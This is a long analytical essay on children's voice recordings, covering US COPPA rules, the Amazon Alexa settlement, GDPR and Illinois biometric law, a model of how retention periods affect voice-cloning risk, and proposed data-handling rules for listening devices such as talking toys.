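The old rule already limited retention to what was reasonably necessary, but some commenters feared that companies would read it as allowing them to keep data indefinitely. The new rule forbids indefinite retention. Each company must also write a retention policy that states why it collects children's data, what business need it has for keeping the data and when it will delete them. It must publish the policy in its online notice. The FTC estimated that this would take about ten hours per company.

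Companies asked for exceptions so they could keep game scores indefinitely or honour lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but it allows a company to keep data for a set time after a child last uses the service if the company explains the need.

The rule sets no maximum number of days, and companies have some freedom to choose the purpose that determines how long they may keep data. The draft had barred retention for a "secondary purpose". After an advertising trade group asked whether this would rule out product improvement, the FTC removed the phrase and confirmed that companies may collect children's data to improve a service if they disclose it. EPIC had proposed a tighter limit, which would have let companies keep data only as long as necessary to provide the service the child or parent requested. The FTC rejected this because it considered the existing limits on collection and retention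 sufficient.

Under EPIC's wording, a toy maker would have had to delete its recording of Max's question about owls soon after answering him. The adopted rule lets the company keep the recording to improve its speech recognition if Dana has consented, but only for as long as is reasonably necessary for that purpose.

### Answering a child without a parent's consent

After the FTC made children's audio files personal information in 2013, companies offering voice search and talking toys needed a parent's consent to record a child's question, even if they turned it into text and deleted the audio straight away. When companies asked about this, the FTC said in its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017) that it would not take action in such cases. The FTC reasoned that there was "little risk" of anyone using the audio file to contact a particular child,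 as quoted in Manatt's *FTC Speaks Out on Children's Voice Recordings*. The law firm Keller and Heckman called the policy "a welcome dose of common sense" in *FTC Releases Guidance on Voice Recordings Under COPPA*.

The 2025 amendments turned this policy into a formal exception. When Max asks his toy how owls sleep, the maker can answer without Dana's prior consent if it meets all of these conditions:

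1. It collects the recording of his voice and no other personal information.
2. It uses the recording only to respond to his request.
3. It does not disclose the recording.
4. It deletes the recording immediately after responding.
5. Its online notice explains how it uses such recordings and that it deletes them at once.

Small changes to what the company does with the same question make the exception lapse:

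| What the toy maker does | Prior consent needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and deletes the audio at once | No | It meets every condition |
| Keeps the clip for a week to look for mistakes | Yes | It did not delete the clip immediately |
| Trains its software on the clip, then deletes it | Yes | Training is another purpose |
| Gives the clip to a company for that company's own use | Yes | This is disclosure |
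| Makes a voiceprint to recognise Max next time | Yes | The exception covers audio files only |
| Has the toy ask for his name | Yes | A name is other personal information |

Consent has to come before the recording, so a company cannot answer a child's question under the exception and later decide to keep the clip for training. The company can send the audio to a speech-recognition supplier that only helps run the service, because that isn't disclosure under the rule.

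The 2017 policy left it unclear whether companies could train models on children's recordings without consent. Fenwick's *FTC's New COPPA Guidance on Recording Children's Voices* warned toy makers that the FTC might regard machine learning as a further use that needed consent. The amended rule prohibits using the recordings for "any other purpose", which makes it hard to argue that training is part of answering a child's question.

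The exception's wording fits two situations badly. When a toy activates by mistake and records Max talking to his mother, nobody has made a request, so the toy is not collecting audio to answer him. Connected toys also send their maker an internet address, which can itself be personal information. A separate exception lets companies use such identifiers to run a service, but it too applies only if they collect "no other personal information", so it is unclear how a toy maker can rely on both exceptions at once.

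The FTC considered a similar exception for biometric identifiers that a company deletes promptly, which industry commenters wanted for age and identity checks. State attorneys general replied that even data held briefly can be attacked or misused, and the FTC decided against the exception. The company therefore needs Dana's consent for a voiceprint that it holds for one second, but not for a recording that it deletes after answering, even though a clone is easier to make from the recording. The recording is safe only if the company actually deletes it.

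### The Alexa case

The main US case about children's voice recordings began in May 2023, when the government sued Amazon in the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Advocacy groups had asked the FTC to investigate four years earlier, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* (2023). More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which contained their names, birth dates and genders, and Amazon linked their recordings to these profiles.

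According to the complaint, Amazon kept recordings and transcripts forever by default, even after a child had stopped using Alexa. In September 2019, two months after the FTC's first formal demand for information, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, but it didn't change the default.

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to respond to their commands, to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition. The government answered that Amazon needed a recording for only "a few seconds" to respond to a request, and that neither of the other reasons justified keeping it forever. The government acknowledged in its complaint that the recordings were useful to Amazon for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults.

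Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon removed the audio but kept the transcript for product development. The transcript also disappeared from the parent's screen, so it looked as though Amazon had deleted both. For about a year, 30,000 employees could access Alexa users' recordings, though roughly half had no business need to.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* sets out the terms. At the annual revenue given in the complaint, the $25 million penalty was about 35 minutes' income for Amazon. The deletion terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023):

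- When a child's profile has been inactive for 18 months, Amazon must delete the child's data within 90 days unless a parent asks it to keep them.
- Amazon must delete voice data when a user asks, and a child's data when a parent asks.
- Amazon may not use deleted data to build or improve models, but it may go on using models that it built before the deletion.

The first term doesn't cover a child who talks to Alexa every week. Those recordings could pile up for years unless a parent deleted them, so the amended rule's published deadline matters. Under the third term, a company that trained on children's recordings before deleting them could keep the benefit. That is in tension with a statement by Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, that the law "does not allow companies to keep children's data forever for any reason", least of all to train algorithms.

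In its advice to other businesses after the case, the FTC added that deletion must extend to backups and separate databases.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC later acted against Apitor Technology, a Chinese maker of toy robots, on 3 September 2025, but over location data rather than voice recordings (Reed Smith, *It's All About the Kids*). Alston & Bird (2025) explain that children controlled the robots through a phone app containing another company's code, which allegedly collected children's locations on Android phones without telling parents or getting their consent. The proposed settlement required Apitor to delete data it had collected unlawfully. The same problem could arise with sound, so a toy maker that uses a supplier's speech software has to know what the supplier collects.

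Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children's Privacy Actions* reviews the Apitor case and four others, which involved YouTube videos, messaging apps, chatbot companions and pornography sites. Disney paid $10 million. In the largest children's privacy case of 2026, which did not involve toys or voice assistants, TikTok agreed in August to pay $400 million, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. In September a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier agreement between TikTok and the FTC, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports.

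The FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over charges that they deceived their customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The FTC did not charge them with breaking the children's rule, so the case is less relevant here than it may sound.

The Alexa case remains the clearest guide to how the FTC treats stored recordings of children. It predates the requirement for a written retention policy and the ban on indefinite retention, so companies have little indication of how long the FTC will let them keep recordings.

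### Europe and Illinois

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings of anyone, child or adult. A company must collect data for a specific purpose, limit the data to what is necessary for that purpose, and keep them in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. For Max's question about owls, these rules lead to much the same result as the US exception, but they also apply to Dana's timer request.

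The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants call for deletion by default once the device has answered. Under the guidelines, a company that discovers a recording made by a false activation should delete it unless it has a valid legal basis for keeping it. The guidelines also recommend making and storing voice templates only on the user's device, which would keep them out of a breach of the company's servers.

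When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states can lower that age to 13. The GDPR's other protections continue into adulthood. Newer European rules on connected toys deal mainly with security. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, for example, requires a stricter security assessment for certain products, including internet-connected toys that talk.

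Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act also protects people of every age, but only their biometric data. A company needs a written release before it obtains someone's voiceprint, and a parent can sign for a child. The company must destroy the voiceprint once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. People can sue under the Act, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Only the FTC or a state attorney general can enforce the COPPA Rule.

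| | Whose data | Raw audio | Voiceprint | When the company must delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA Rule | Children under 13 | Covered | Covered | When no longer reasonably necessary, by a date in its published policy |
| GDPR | Everyone | Covered | Covered, with stricter rules if used to identify someone | When the purpose no longer requires the data |
| Illinois | Everyone | Not covered | Covered | When the purpose is met, or within three years of last contact if that is sooner |

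Miko's policy of keeping biometric data for up to three years after a child last uses its robot matches the outer limit in Illinois, but the law there requires deletion sooner if the purpose for collecting the data has ended. If Miko needed a voiceprint only to recognise a child using the robot, that purpose may have ended when the child gave the toy away.

### What these laws leave out

The US consent and retention rules do not apply to recordings a company makes after a child's thirteenth birthday. A 14-year-old's voice is as easy to use in a fake emergency call as a 12-year-old's, and probably easier to clone with models trained on adults. The FTC could not have closed this gap because Congress set the age limit in the 1998 act. The COPPA 2.0 bill would extend the law to teenagers under 17, but Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) reported in June that Congress had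 stalled again on children's privacy.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the bankrupt company Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, planned to auction the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts on 1 December, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. It had told users that it would not sell their personal information. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policies or honour deletion requests. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). The children's rule does not protect any users aged 13 to 17. This auction was for chat histories, but a bankrupt company could try to sell an archive of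 recordings in the same way.

**Bystanders.** Dana can consent for Max but not for the friend who comes over to play. *From the Mouths of Babes*, a commentary on the 2017 policy by the law firm BakerHostetler on JD Supra, makes this point about connected toys. A toy that answers and deletes at once avoids the problem, since the exception covers any child who asks it something. A toy that stores conversations under Dana's consent may be storing the friend's voice unlawfully, and its maker may have no way to tell the two children apart without making voiceprints of both. The children's rule does not protect Dana's father when he talks to the toy, because he is an adult.

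Illinois's biometric law sets a deadline for destroying a voiceprint but not the recording it could be computed from. Because a company can compute a voiceprint from a recording, a coalition of state attorneys general asked the FTC to include voice recordings in its definition of biometric identifiers. The FTC kept the two separate, but this has less effect under its own rule, which already counts children's audio files as personal information. In Illinois, a company could keep an adult's or a teenager's recordings for years without breaching the biometric law, as long as it never made a voiceprint. Someone who stole those recordings could use them as reference clips to clone the voices.

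One argument for Illinois's narrower definition of biometric data is that a law covering every recording would require a signed release for each voicemail and home video a company stores. Commenters similarly told the FTC that voice data do not necessarily identify anyone. That argument is weaker for recordings in a device account, which are already attached to a name.

State laws on AI companions mostly address harms unrelated to voice recordings. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It sets no deadline for deleting those users' recordings.

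## What a shorter retention period changes

The US children's privacy rule requires companies to publish a deadline for deleting recordings but largely lets them choose its length. With a shorter deadline, a thief who copies a company's files gets recordings of fewer children. It does little to protect the children whose recordings are still there, because a single day's speech is far more than a cloning model needs.

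### How much speech a toy company would hold

Suppose that Max speaks to his toy for 20 minutes a day, which would take about 40 minutes of play if he did half the talking. Twenty minutes is probably a high estimate.

If the company kept his recordings for one day instead of 30, it would hold 20 minutes of his speech instead of ten hours. Those 20 minutes would still contain 120 ten-second clips, each long enough to serve as a reference clip.

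Current systems usually need at least three seconds. To see how quickly the company would have to delete recordings to hold less than that, let $T$ be the retention period in hours. The amount stored, averaged over the whole day and night, is

$$\text{stored speech} = 1200\ \text{seconds} \times \frac{T}{24}$$

This equals three seconds when $T$ is 0.06 hours, or 3.6 minutes. Even that is too long, because the average includes all the hours when Max isn't playing. During a conversation, the last 3.6 minutes contain about 108 seconds of his speech. To hold less than three seconds of his speech then, the company would have to delete audio within about six seconds of recording it.

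Some children talk to a toy much less. *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot that ten children aged four to six had at home for eight days. They used it on 5.9 days on average, for 1.41 hours per child, including the robot's stories and questions. Each child heard about 14 stories. The robot asked about seven questions per story, and a typical answer was four words long. That is roughly 400 words per child, or perhaps three minutes of speech in eight days.

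At that rate, about 24 seconds a day, a company could keep recordings for three hours before the average amount of stored speech passed three seconds, so even for these children a one-day retention period is too long.

Toys built for open conversation probably record more. Haivivi, which makes the talking toy BubblePal, said in its own publicity in 2024 that children spent over 30 minutes a day with it. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews children's media, describes AI toys that limit free use to 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day.

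### Fewer children in the files

Shorter retention does reduce the number of children a theft affects. Suppose that each child plays with the toy on 40% of days, and that playing on one day doesn't affect the chance of playing on the next. If the company keeps recordings for $D$ days, the chance that a one-time thief finds a particular child's voice is

$$P(\text{exposed}) = 1 - 0.6^{D}$$

where 0.6 is the chance that the child doesn't play on a given day. For periods shorter than a day, the table assumes one 40-minute session on each day of play and a theft at a random moment.

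| Recordings kept for | Average speech stored from a child who plays daily | Children whose voices a thief would find, if each plays on 40% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 hours | nearly all |
| 7 days | 2 hours 20 minutes | 97% |
| 1 day | 20 minutes | 40% |
| 1 hour | 50 seconds | 3% |
| 3.6 minutes | 3 seconds | 1% |

Cutting the period from 30 days to seven protects almost nobody, but cutting it to one day protects 60% of the children, and an hour protects 97%. The remaining 3% would be little better off, because they would have played within the past hour and the company would hold an average of about 12 minutes of speech from each of them. Even with a limit of 3.6 minutes, it would hold about a minute and a half from each child the thief found.

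The 97% figure for seven days depends on all children playing equally often. In the *ELLA* experiment, some children used the robot on two days and others on all eight. Suppose instead that half the children have stopped using the toy and the other half play on 80% of days. The average is still 40%, but a thief would find recordings of about half the children whether the company kept recordings for seven days or 30. If the company never deleted anything, he would find recordings of all the children. In that case, the main benefit of a deadline is that it removes the recordings of children who have stopped playing.

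### Less speech and less private content

A shorter period also leaves a thief less material for copying how a child talks. The benefit is modest, because current models can use only about ten minutes of speech for prosody, and Max produces that in half a day of play. Longer storage still helps a thief somewhat. Researchers fine-tuned models on famous people with one to three hours of speech, which Max would take three to nine days to produce. Recordings from several days also capture him in different moods and are more likely to include some made in a quiet room.

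Deleting recordings sooner can limit what a thief learns about the family, but only if the transcripts are deleted too. Thacker (2026), who helped find the open console at the toy maker Bondu, praises the company in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* for deleting audio automatically after a set period. But this didn't protect the rest of the data. The console showed transcripts and the goals that parents had set for their children, and a separate flaw let Thacker and a colleague retrieve a child's profile by guessing its ID number.

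Miko's chief executive responded to the senators' findings by saying that the company does not store children's voice recordings, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026). Even if that is true, the toy's exposed replies revealed private details.

### An intruder who stays

So far the thief has copied the files once and left. An intruder who stays in the company's systems also gets the recordings that arrive in the meantime. If $R$ is the retention period and $S$ is the length of the stay, both in days, the speech at risk from a child who plays daily is

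$$\text{speech at risk} = (R + S) \times 20\ \text{minutes}$$

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, based on the security firm's investigations of break-ins, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. These figures cover many kinds of organisations, and a small toy company might take longer to notice an intruder.

If the thief has access for 14 days, the speech at risk is 14 hours and 40 minutes when the company keeps recordings for 30 days, five hours when it keeps them for one day, and up to 4 hours and 40 minutes when it stores nothing. Nearly every child would play at least once in those 14 days, so a short retention period would no longer keep many children's speech from the thief.

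Going from one day of storage to none helps more than the 20 minutes of speech it saves by this arithmetic, because it makes the intruder's task harder. He can copy stored files all at once, but without them he has to intercept speech as it arrives and keep doing so unnoticed. He gets no speech from children who stopped playing before the break-in, and almost none from anyone if his access is brief.

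Live access to conversations is a realistic worry. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) summarised an investigation by The Verge into a talking robot that adults and children use. The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations, about 190 per robot. When a reporter talked to a newly bought robot for ten minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

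Azdoufal also changed the robot's memory and what it said. An intruder with that much control could presumably make a toy keep a child talking, and no retention rule would prevent that.

### Children whose voices are already public

The main objection to strict deletion is that a scammer can take a child's voice from a family video on social media, the source most press accounts name. If Max's voice is already public, deleting the toy's recordings changes little.

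How much it changes depends on how many children are in that position. Let $q$ be the chance that a scammer could get a usable clip of a child elsewhere, and $d$ the chance that he could get one from the toy company. If the two are independent, deleting the company's recordings lowers his overall chance of getting a clip by

$$d\,(1 - q)$$

This is close to zero for a podcaster and close to $d$ for a child with no public recordings.

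No survey seems to have measured how many children have their voices online. The figures that sound most favourable to the objection mostly count other kinds of sharing. *Sharenting on TikTok* (2024) cites an earlier survey in which 82% of parents who use social media had posted about their children, but that figure includes text and photos. CARE's *Children at risk of online harm from parents sharing photos, study finds* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 1,000 UK parents post images of their children. In Türkiye, about half of the 1,483 parents surveyed in *Development and Validation of the Sharenting Behavior Scale Among Parents* (Tosuntaş and Griffiths, 2026) never posted about their children, and those who did shared photos far more often than videos.

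O'Leary and Marechal (2026), in *DPC & CNIL Sharenting Research*, give the most useful figures because they also asked who could see the posts. They surveyed about 1,000 parents in each of Ireland and France in late 2025 for the two countries' privacy regulators. Their percentages apply only to parents who share, so the last two rows below convert them to percentages of all parents surveyed.

| Share of all parents surveyed | Ireland | France |
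|---|---|---|
| Shared anything about their children online in the past year | 75% | 71% |
| Shared videos | 48% | 40% |
| Typically let anyone online see what they shared | 6% | 5% |

WhatsApp was the most common channel in both countries, and most parents shared only with people they chose or with followers of a private account. The 5% and 6% may underestimate public exposure, because parents who usually post privately may sometimes post publicly. About a fifth of parents in each country had shared something about their children on YouTube, TikTok or Twitch, where videos are often public, though not every video contains the child's voice. A reasonable range for children with a public recording is therefore 5% to 20%, and deleting a toy's recordings would matter for the other 80% to 95%.

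Some private videos leak too, since a relative might repost one or a parent might accept a stranger as a follower. But even if scammers got every video that parents shared, those videos would include fewer than half of the children in both countries.

A public video is also less useful to a scammer than a recording tied to an account. About half of the parents who shared content had never included identifying details such as the child's name, age or school. The service behind Eiliko stored more than 31,000 children's profiles, and Azdoufal said it kept profiles alongside email addresses. One adult's profile included the note that she "has difficulty trusting family members". A scammer with such a database would have thousands of families in one place instead of having to find each one on social media.

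The Eiliko exposure also included some sound. Short recordings were available at public web addresses, including commands to the robots and one with a baby crying in the background. TechSpot does not give the number of recordings or connect them to the children's profiles. If a company held a voice clip for each of 31,000 children, and a fifth of those children already had public recordings, a theft would expose the voices of about 25,000 children for the first time.

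The objection still has some force. A scammer cannot plausibly use a seven-year-old's cloned voice to claim to have wrecked a car, and a young child's cloned voice might not convince a parent in a fake kidnapping. Deleting toy recordings might therefore prevent few losses today. That would weaken the case for deletion if the recordings were valuable, but they have little value once the toy has answered the child.

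### Deleting each utterance

A retention limit of 30 days, one day or even one hour leaves enough speech to clone the voice of any child who has just used the toy. The deadline therefore has to start from each stretch of speech that the toy answers, and the company has to delete the recording as soon as the toy no longer needs it.

The *ELLA* robot transcribes a child's speech as the child talks, treats the child's turn as over after at most 1.5 seconds of silence, and sends the text to a language model that plans the reply. The researchers kept audio and video to study the children, but the robot didn't need those recordings to continue the conversation.

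The toy maker Curio describes a similar practice in *The Truth About AI Toys and Emotional Attachment*, promising to delete a child's audio as soon as it has a transcript, and the transcript after 90 days. If Curio does this, a thief would find no voice recordings but could still read up to 30 hours of conversation from a child who talked as much as Max.

Suppose a company has 68,000 toys in use, as many as there are Eiliko robots, and each has one child who plays for 40 minutes on 40% of days. With one-day retention, a thief would find 20 minutes of speech from each of about 27,000 children. If the company deleted each utterance after answering it, the thief would find at most one utterance from each of the roughly 750 children playing at that moment.

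Engineers can't listen to a failed exchange once the recording is deleted. This matters because speech recognition makes mistakes with young children. The *ELLA* robot, for example, sometimes said goodbye and shut down after a child had asked for another story.

### What the model leaves out

These calculations assume that a theft happens, and nobody knows how often it does. They also assume that deletion removes every copy. If a company deleted each utterance but a backup remained for 30 days, or a supplier kept a copy, the company would be back in the first row of the table. A stored voiceprint would also remain after the audio was deleted.

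The model counts only the child's voice, but other people are often in the room. According to parents' diaries in the *ELLA* experiment, a parent was present at 42 sessions, more than half of the total. Current cloning models copy adults' voices better than children's, and scammers can use a parent's voice in more of their stories, so a toy's recordings may put Dana at greater risk than Max.

Finally, in the model, every second of speech is equally useful, however old it is. Children's voices change as they grow, so recordings of Max at seven would probably make a poor clone of him at 17. A company that kept his recordings for ten years would not expose him to ten times the cloning risk of one that kept them for a year, but it would still hold everything he had told the toy.

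## Data rules for listening devices, and stricter ones for minors

A company that deletes each recording after answering it still has to decide what to do about voiceprints, training data, backups and people talking in the background. These six rules would cover any listening device:

1. Recognise speech on the device where possible. If the audio has to go to a server, delete it as soon as the device has replied.
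2. Keep nothing from false activations and nothing that bystanders say.
3. Store recordings only if the user separately agrees, for a period that ends by itself, and keep them apart from names and contacts.
4. Treat voiceprints like recordings.
5. Keep customers' audio out of training unless they agree to it.
6. Delete the copies in backups and at suppliers too, and prove it.

Six more would apply to users under 18:

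7. Store no raw audio unless a parent asks for it to solve a particular problem.
8. Make no voiceprints.
9. Train no models on their recordings.
10. Offer no feature that can clone their voice.
11. Show parents the text of conversations for a limited time, then delete it.
12. Keep these protections in place until the user turns 18.

### Recognising speech on the device

A thief cannot copy recordings that never reached the company's servers, so it is safest to turn speech into text on the device. However, speech recognition makes more mistakes with children than with adults, and a toy can run only a small model.

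Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, measured how much accuracy is lost with a smaller model. They fine-tuned several sizes of OpenAI's Whisper on 144 hours of speech from American pupils aged 8 to 11 talking to a virtual science tutor, then ran the smaller versions on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a credit card.

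| Whisper model | Parameters | Word errors before fine-tuning | Word errors after | Time to transcribe 9 seconds on the Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 39 million | 28.0% | 15.9% | 3.5 s |
| base.en | 74 million | 22.9% | 13.9% | 5.5 s |
| small.en | 244 million | 18.8% | 13.0% | 16.9 s |
| large-v3 | 1,550 million | 17.6% | not reported | not run |

After fine-tuning, the smallest model got about one word in six wrong, slightly better than an untuned model 40 times its size and only three percentage points worse than the best fine-tuned model in the test.

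Speed is the bigger problem. A child who asks a nine-second question would wait 3.5 seconds before the toy could start working on an answer. Shorter questions may not be much faster, because the model does almost as much computation for a nine-second clip as for a 30-second one. A recogniser that works while the child is still talking, like the one in the *ELLA* robot, would shorten the wait. A bigger model is not an option on the same computer, because small.en heated the processor until it had to slow down.

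The accuracy figures are probably optimistic for a seven-year-old speaking in a kitchen. The researchers played only three clips to the device's microphone, in a sound booth, and errors rose for the noisiest clip. Speech recognition also makes more errors with younger children. In *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization*, Tushar, Miao and Tong (2026) ran Whisper's largest model on English speech from children with Mandarin accents. It got 27.3% of the words wrong for ages 6 to 10 and 12.0% for ages 11 to 15. A server would struggle with young children as well, so these errors don't justify sending their speech off the device.

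Small models may still improve. Arboleda, Hjelmeset and colleagues (2026), in *Edge Phoneme Recognition for Children's Speech through Age-Aware Training*, trained a 94-million-parameter model to recognise the individual sounds in children's speech and estimate the speaker's age at the same time. It beat models with 317 million parameters on a competition's test data and performed nearly as well as combinations of models 90 times its size.

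On-device recognition makes each toy more expensive, because it needs a faster processor and more memory. The toy can still send the text to a server, where a large language model writes the answer. If a product's hardware is too weak for a small recogniser, the server should transcribe the speech as it arrives, keep the audio only in working memory, and delete it once the reply has been sent.

If a manufacturer promises that its device sends only text, an outsider can check by measuring the device's internet traffic. Ten minutes of speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second, a low rate, takes up 1.2 megabytes. The same speech as text takes up about 9 kilobytes, less than a hundredth as much. Encryption hides what the device sends but does not hide a difference of that size. The test should run for several days, in case the device saves audio and sends it later. A promise to delete audio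 from a server is harder to check, because an independent auditor would have to inspect the server.

### False activations and bystanders

A false activation can record people who did not know a device was listening, sometimes for long enough to yield a good reference clip.

A device that transcribes speech itself can delete the audio immediately if the transcript contains no request. If a server does the final wake-word check, it should delete the audio when the check fails and log only the time. Features that keep listening after a reply should stay off until the user turns them on.

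This rule deprives companies of recordings of false activations, which are the best material for training a device to avoid them. But a company can make such recordings itself by playing television to its own devices, as researchers did in 2020 to count false activations. Outsiders can check a product the same way, by playing it a day of television and comparing its network traffic with the activations it shows the customer.

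Bystanders are harder to deal with. Dana's agreement to store her recordings doesn't cover her father, who may ask the smart speaker about the weather, or a friend of Max's talking in the background. Removing one voice from a recording is difficult. Tushar and colleagues mixed recordings of two people and used software to extract one voice. The software worked best with two adults and worst with two children, whose voices are alike. It also needed a sample of the voice to be extracted.

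The company should therefore delete doubtful clips instead of trying to clean them. An adult who opts in can have a voiceprint on her own device, which uses it to keep only clips that contain her voice and no one else's. To test this, two people can talk at once near the device and then ask the company for a copy of everything it stored. If the copy includes that clip, the rule has failed, though its absence would not prove that the company deleted it.

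### Recordings that adults agree to store

Some adults have good reasons to let a company keep their recordings. For example, a man whose speech is slurred after a stroke might want the software to learn how he talks. The company should ask for this permission separately from its general terms, and the device should work just as well if he refuses. His permission might end after 90 days unless he renews it, and the company might keep each recording for 30 days. Both periods are judgements, but the permission has to expire automatically because people forget settings they changed years ago. Anyone can check that it does by opting in, letting the period run out and requesting their data.

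Storing the recordings apart from names and contacts makes them less useful to a scammer, who needs to know whom to call. The company can file them under random identifiers and keep the list that links identifiers to customers in another system, run by different staff. Support staff can then no longer look up a customer's recordings directly. The separation is also incomplete, because speaker embeddings can match a nameless recording to a named one.

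**Anonymization.** Software can disguise the voice before the company stores the recording. A typical system separates the speech content and pitch from the speaker embedding, replaces that embedding with another, and generates new speech. Researchers test such systems with an attacker, a program that tries to tell whether a disguised clip and a genuine one come from the same person. In this test, a high equal error rate is good, and 50% is ideal.

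*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports the results of a contest between systems for adult speech. In *LiveAnon*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that disguises speech while the person is still talking, and tested it against the contest's attacker from 2024 and a stronger one from 2026. Tushar's team adapted a system to children's speech.

| Speech and method | Attacker | Attacker's error rate, original and disguised | Word errors, original and disguised |
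|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, transcribed and re-spoken by a synthetic voice | 2024 contest | 4.6%, 49.5% | 1.9%, 3.8% |
| Adults, LiveAnon | 2024 contest | 5.2%, 32.3% | 1.8%, 4.3% |
| Adults, LiveAnon | 2026 contest | 4.8%, 18.0% | 1.8%, 4.3% |
| Children aged 8 to 11 | Off-the-shelf software | 15.4%, 45.1% | 14.6%, 16.6% |
| Children aged 6 to 10 | Off-the-shelf software | 4.3%, 39.9% | 27.3%, 43.4% |

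The best protection came from turning speech into text and having a synthetic voice read it out, which removes almost everything except the words. Software identified the speaker's emotion 71% of the time in the original recordings but only 31% of the time afterwards. Random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time. A company that needs only the words can store the text and skip the synthetic voice.

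Methods that keep more of the speech protect it less, and their protection weakens as attackers improve. The attacker's error rate against LiveAnon fell from 32.3% to 18.0% when a new attacker was used. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026) explains that the new attacker first learned from a very large amount of speech that software had converted to another voice. Four of the best systems in the 2024 contest also had error rates of at least 40%, but stronger attackers from a follow-up contest lowered those rates to between 20% and 30%. A disguise that works when a company stores a recording may therefore no longer work a year later.

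The results for children overstate how well the disguise works, because the attacker was ordinary speaker-recognition software, trained mainly on adults, that had never processed disguised speech. Against LiveAnon, an attacker trained only on original speech had an error rate of 48.8%, compared with 32.3% for one trained on disguised speech, so a better-trained attacker would probably identify the children more accurately too. The disguise also made the younger children's speech much harder to understand, with 43% of the words wrong.

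Averages can hide people whom anonymization does not protect at all. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 5,000 speakers in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* and found that most were either easy or hard to re-identify, with few in between. Which speakers were easy to re-identify depended on the attacker, the anonymization method and the amount of speech. A company therefore can't identify the vulnerable customers in advance and delete only their recordings.

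These tests measured whether software could link a disguised clip to a person, not whether someone could clone the person's voice from it. Cloning is probably harder, because the clip no longer has the original timbre. Anonymization is therefore a useful extra protection for adults who choose to store recordings, but a poor reason to store children's. LiveAnon also runs on a powerful desktop graphics card, with a delay of 0.34 to 0.5 seconds, so a toy would have to send the undisguised voice to a server to be anonymized.

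**Anti-cloning noise.** Before storing a clip, a company could instead add noise that disrupts cloning software. Jin and colleagues tested this on clips from audiobook readers, using one of the strongest protection tools. The table gives the share of clones that speaker-recognition software accepted as the person they copied.

| Cloning model | Clean clip | Clip with protective noise | Noise, then noise-removal software |
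|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 94% | 27% | 72% |
| Higgs Audio | 94% | 47% | 74% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 97% | 76% | 83% |
| Higgs TTS 3 | 96% | 87% | 85% |

The noise worked well against F5-TTS until the researchers cleaned the clips with ordinary software. It hardly affected Higgs TTS 3, although it had halved the success rate of Higgs Audio, another model from the same family. Measured by similarity scores, the noise kept some of its effect on F5-TTS after cleaning. The score fell from 0.56 to 0.18 and recovered only to 0.33. For Higgs TTS 3, it fell from 0.56 to 0.48 and stayed there. A thief with a protected clip can use the model least affected by the noise, or wait for a better one. A company has the safer option of not keeping the clip.

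### Voiceprints

Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, showed that software can produce speech that matches a stored speaker embedding, or voiceprint, without a recording of the person. A company that deletes recordings but keeps voiceprints has therefore not removed the risk of impersonation. A stolen voiceprint is also hard to replace, because people can't change their voice the way they change a password.

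Each voiceprint should follow the same rules as a recording. The company should ask for separate permission, set an end date and keep the voiceprint apart from names and contacts. Ideally, it should store the voiceprint in a protected part of the device's own chip, as the European regulators recommend. Dana would say a few phrases, and the device would compute the voiceprint and then delete the phrases.

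This is somewhat less convenient, because Dana would have to repeat the phrases on each new device and the company could not use its servers to refine her voiceprint over time. People who don't want a voiceprint could still hear their own calendar by confirming on their phone that they made the request.

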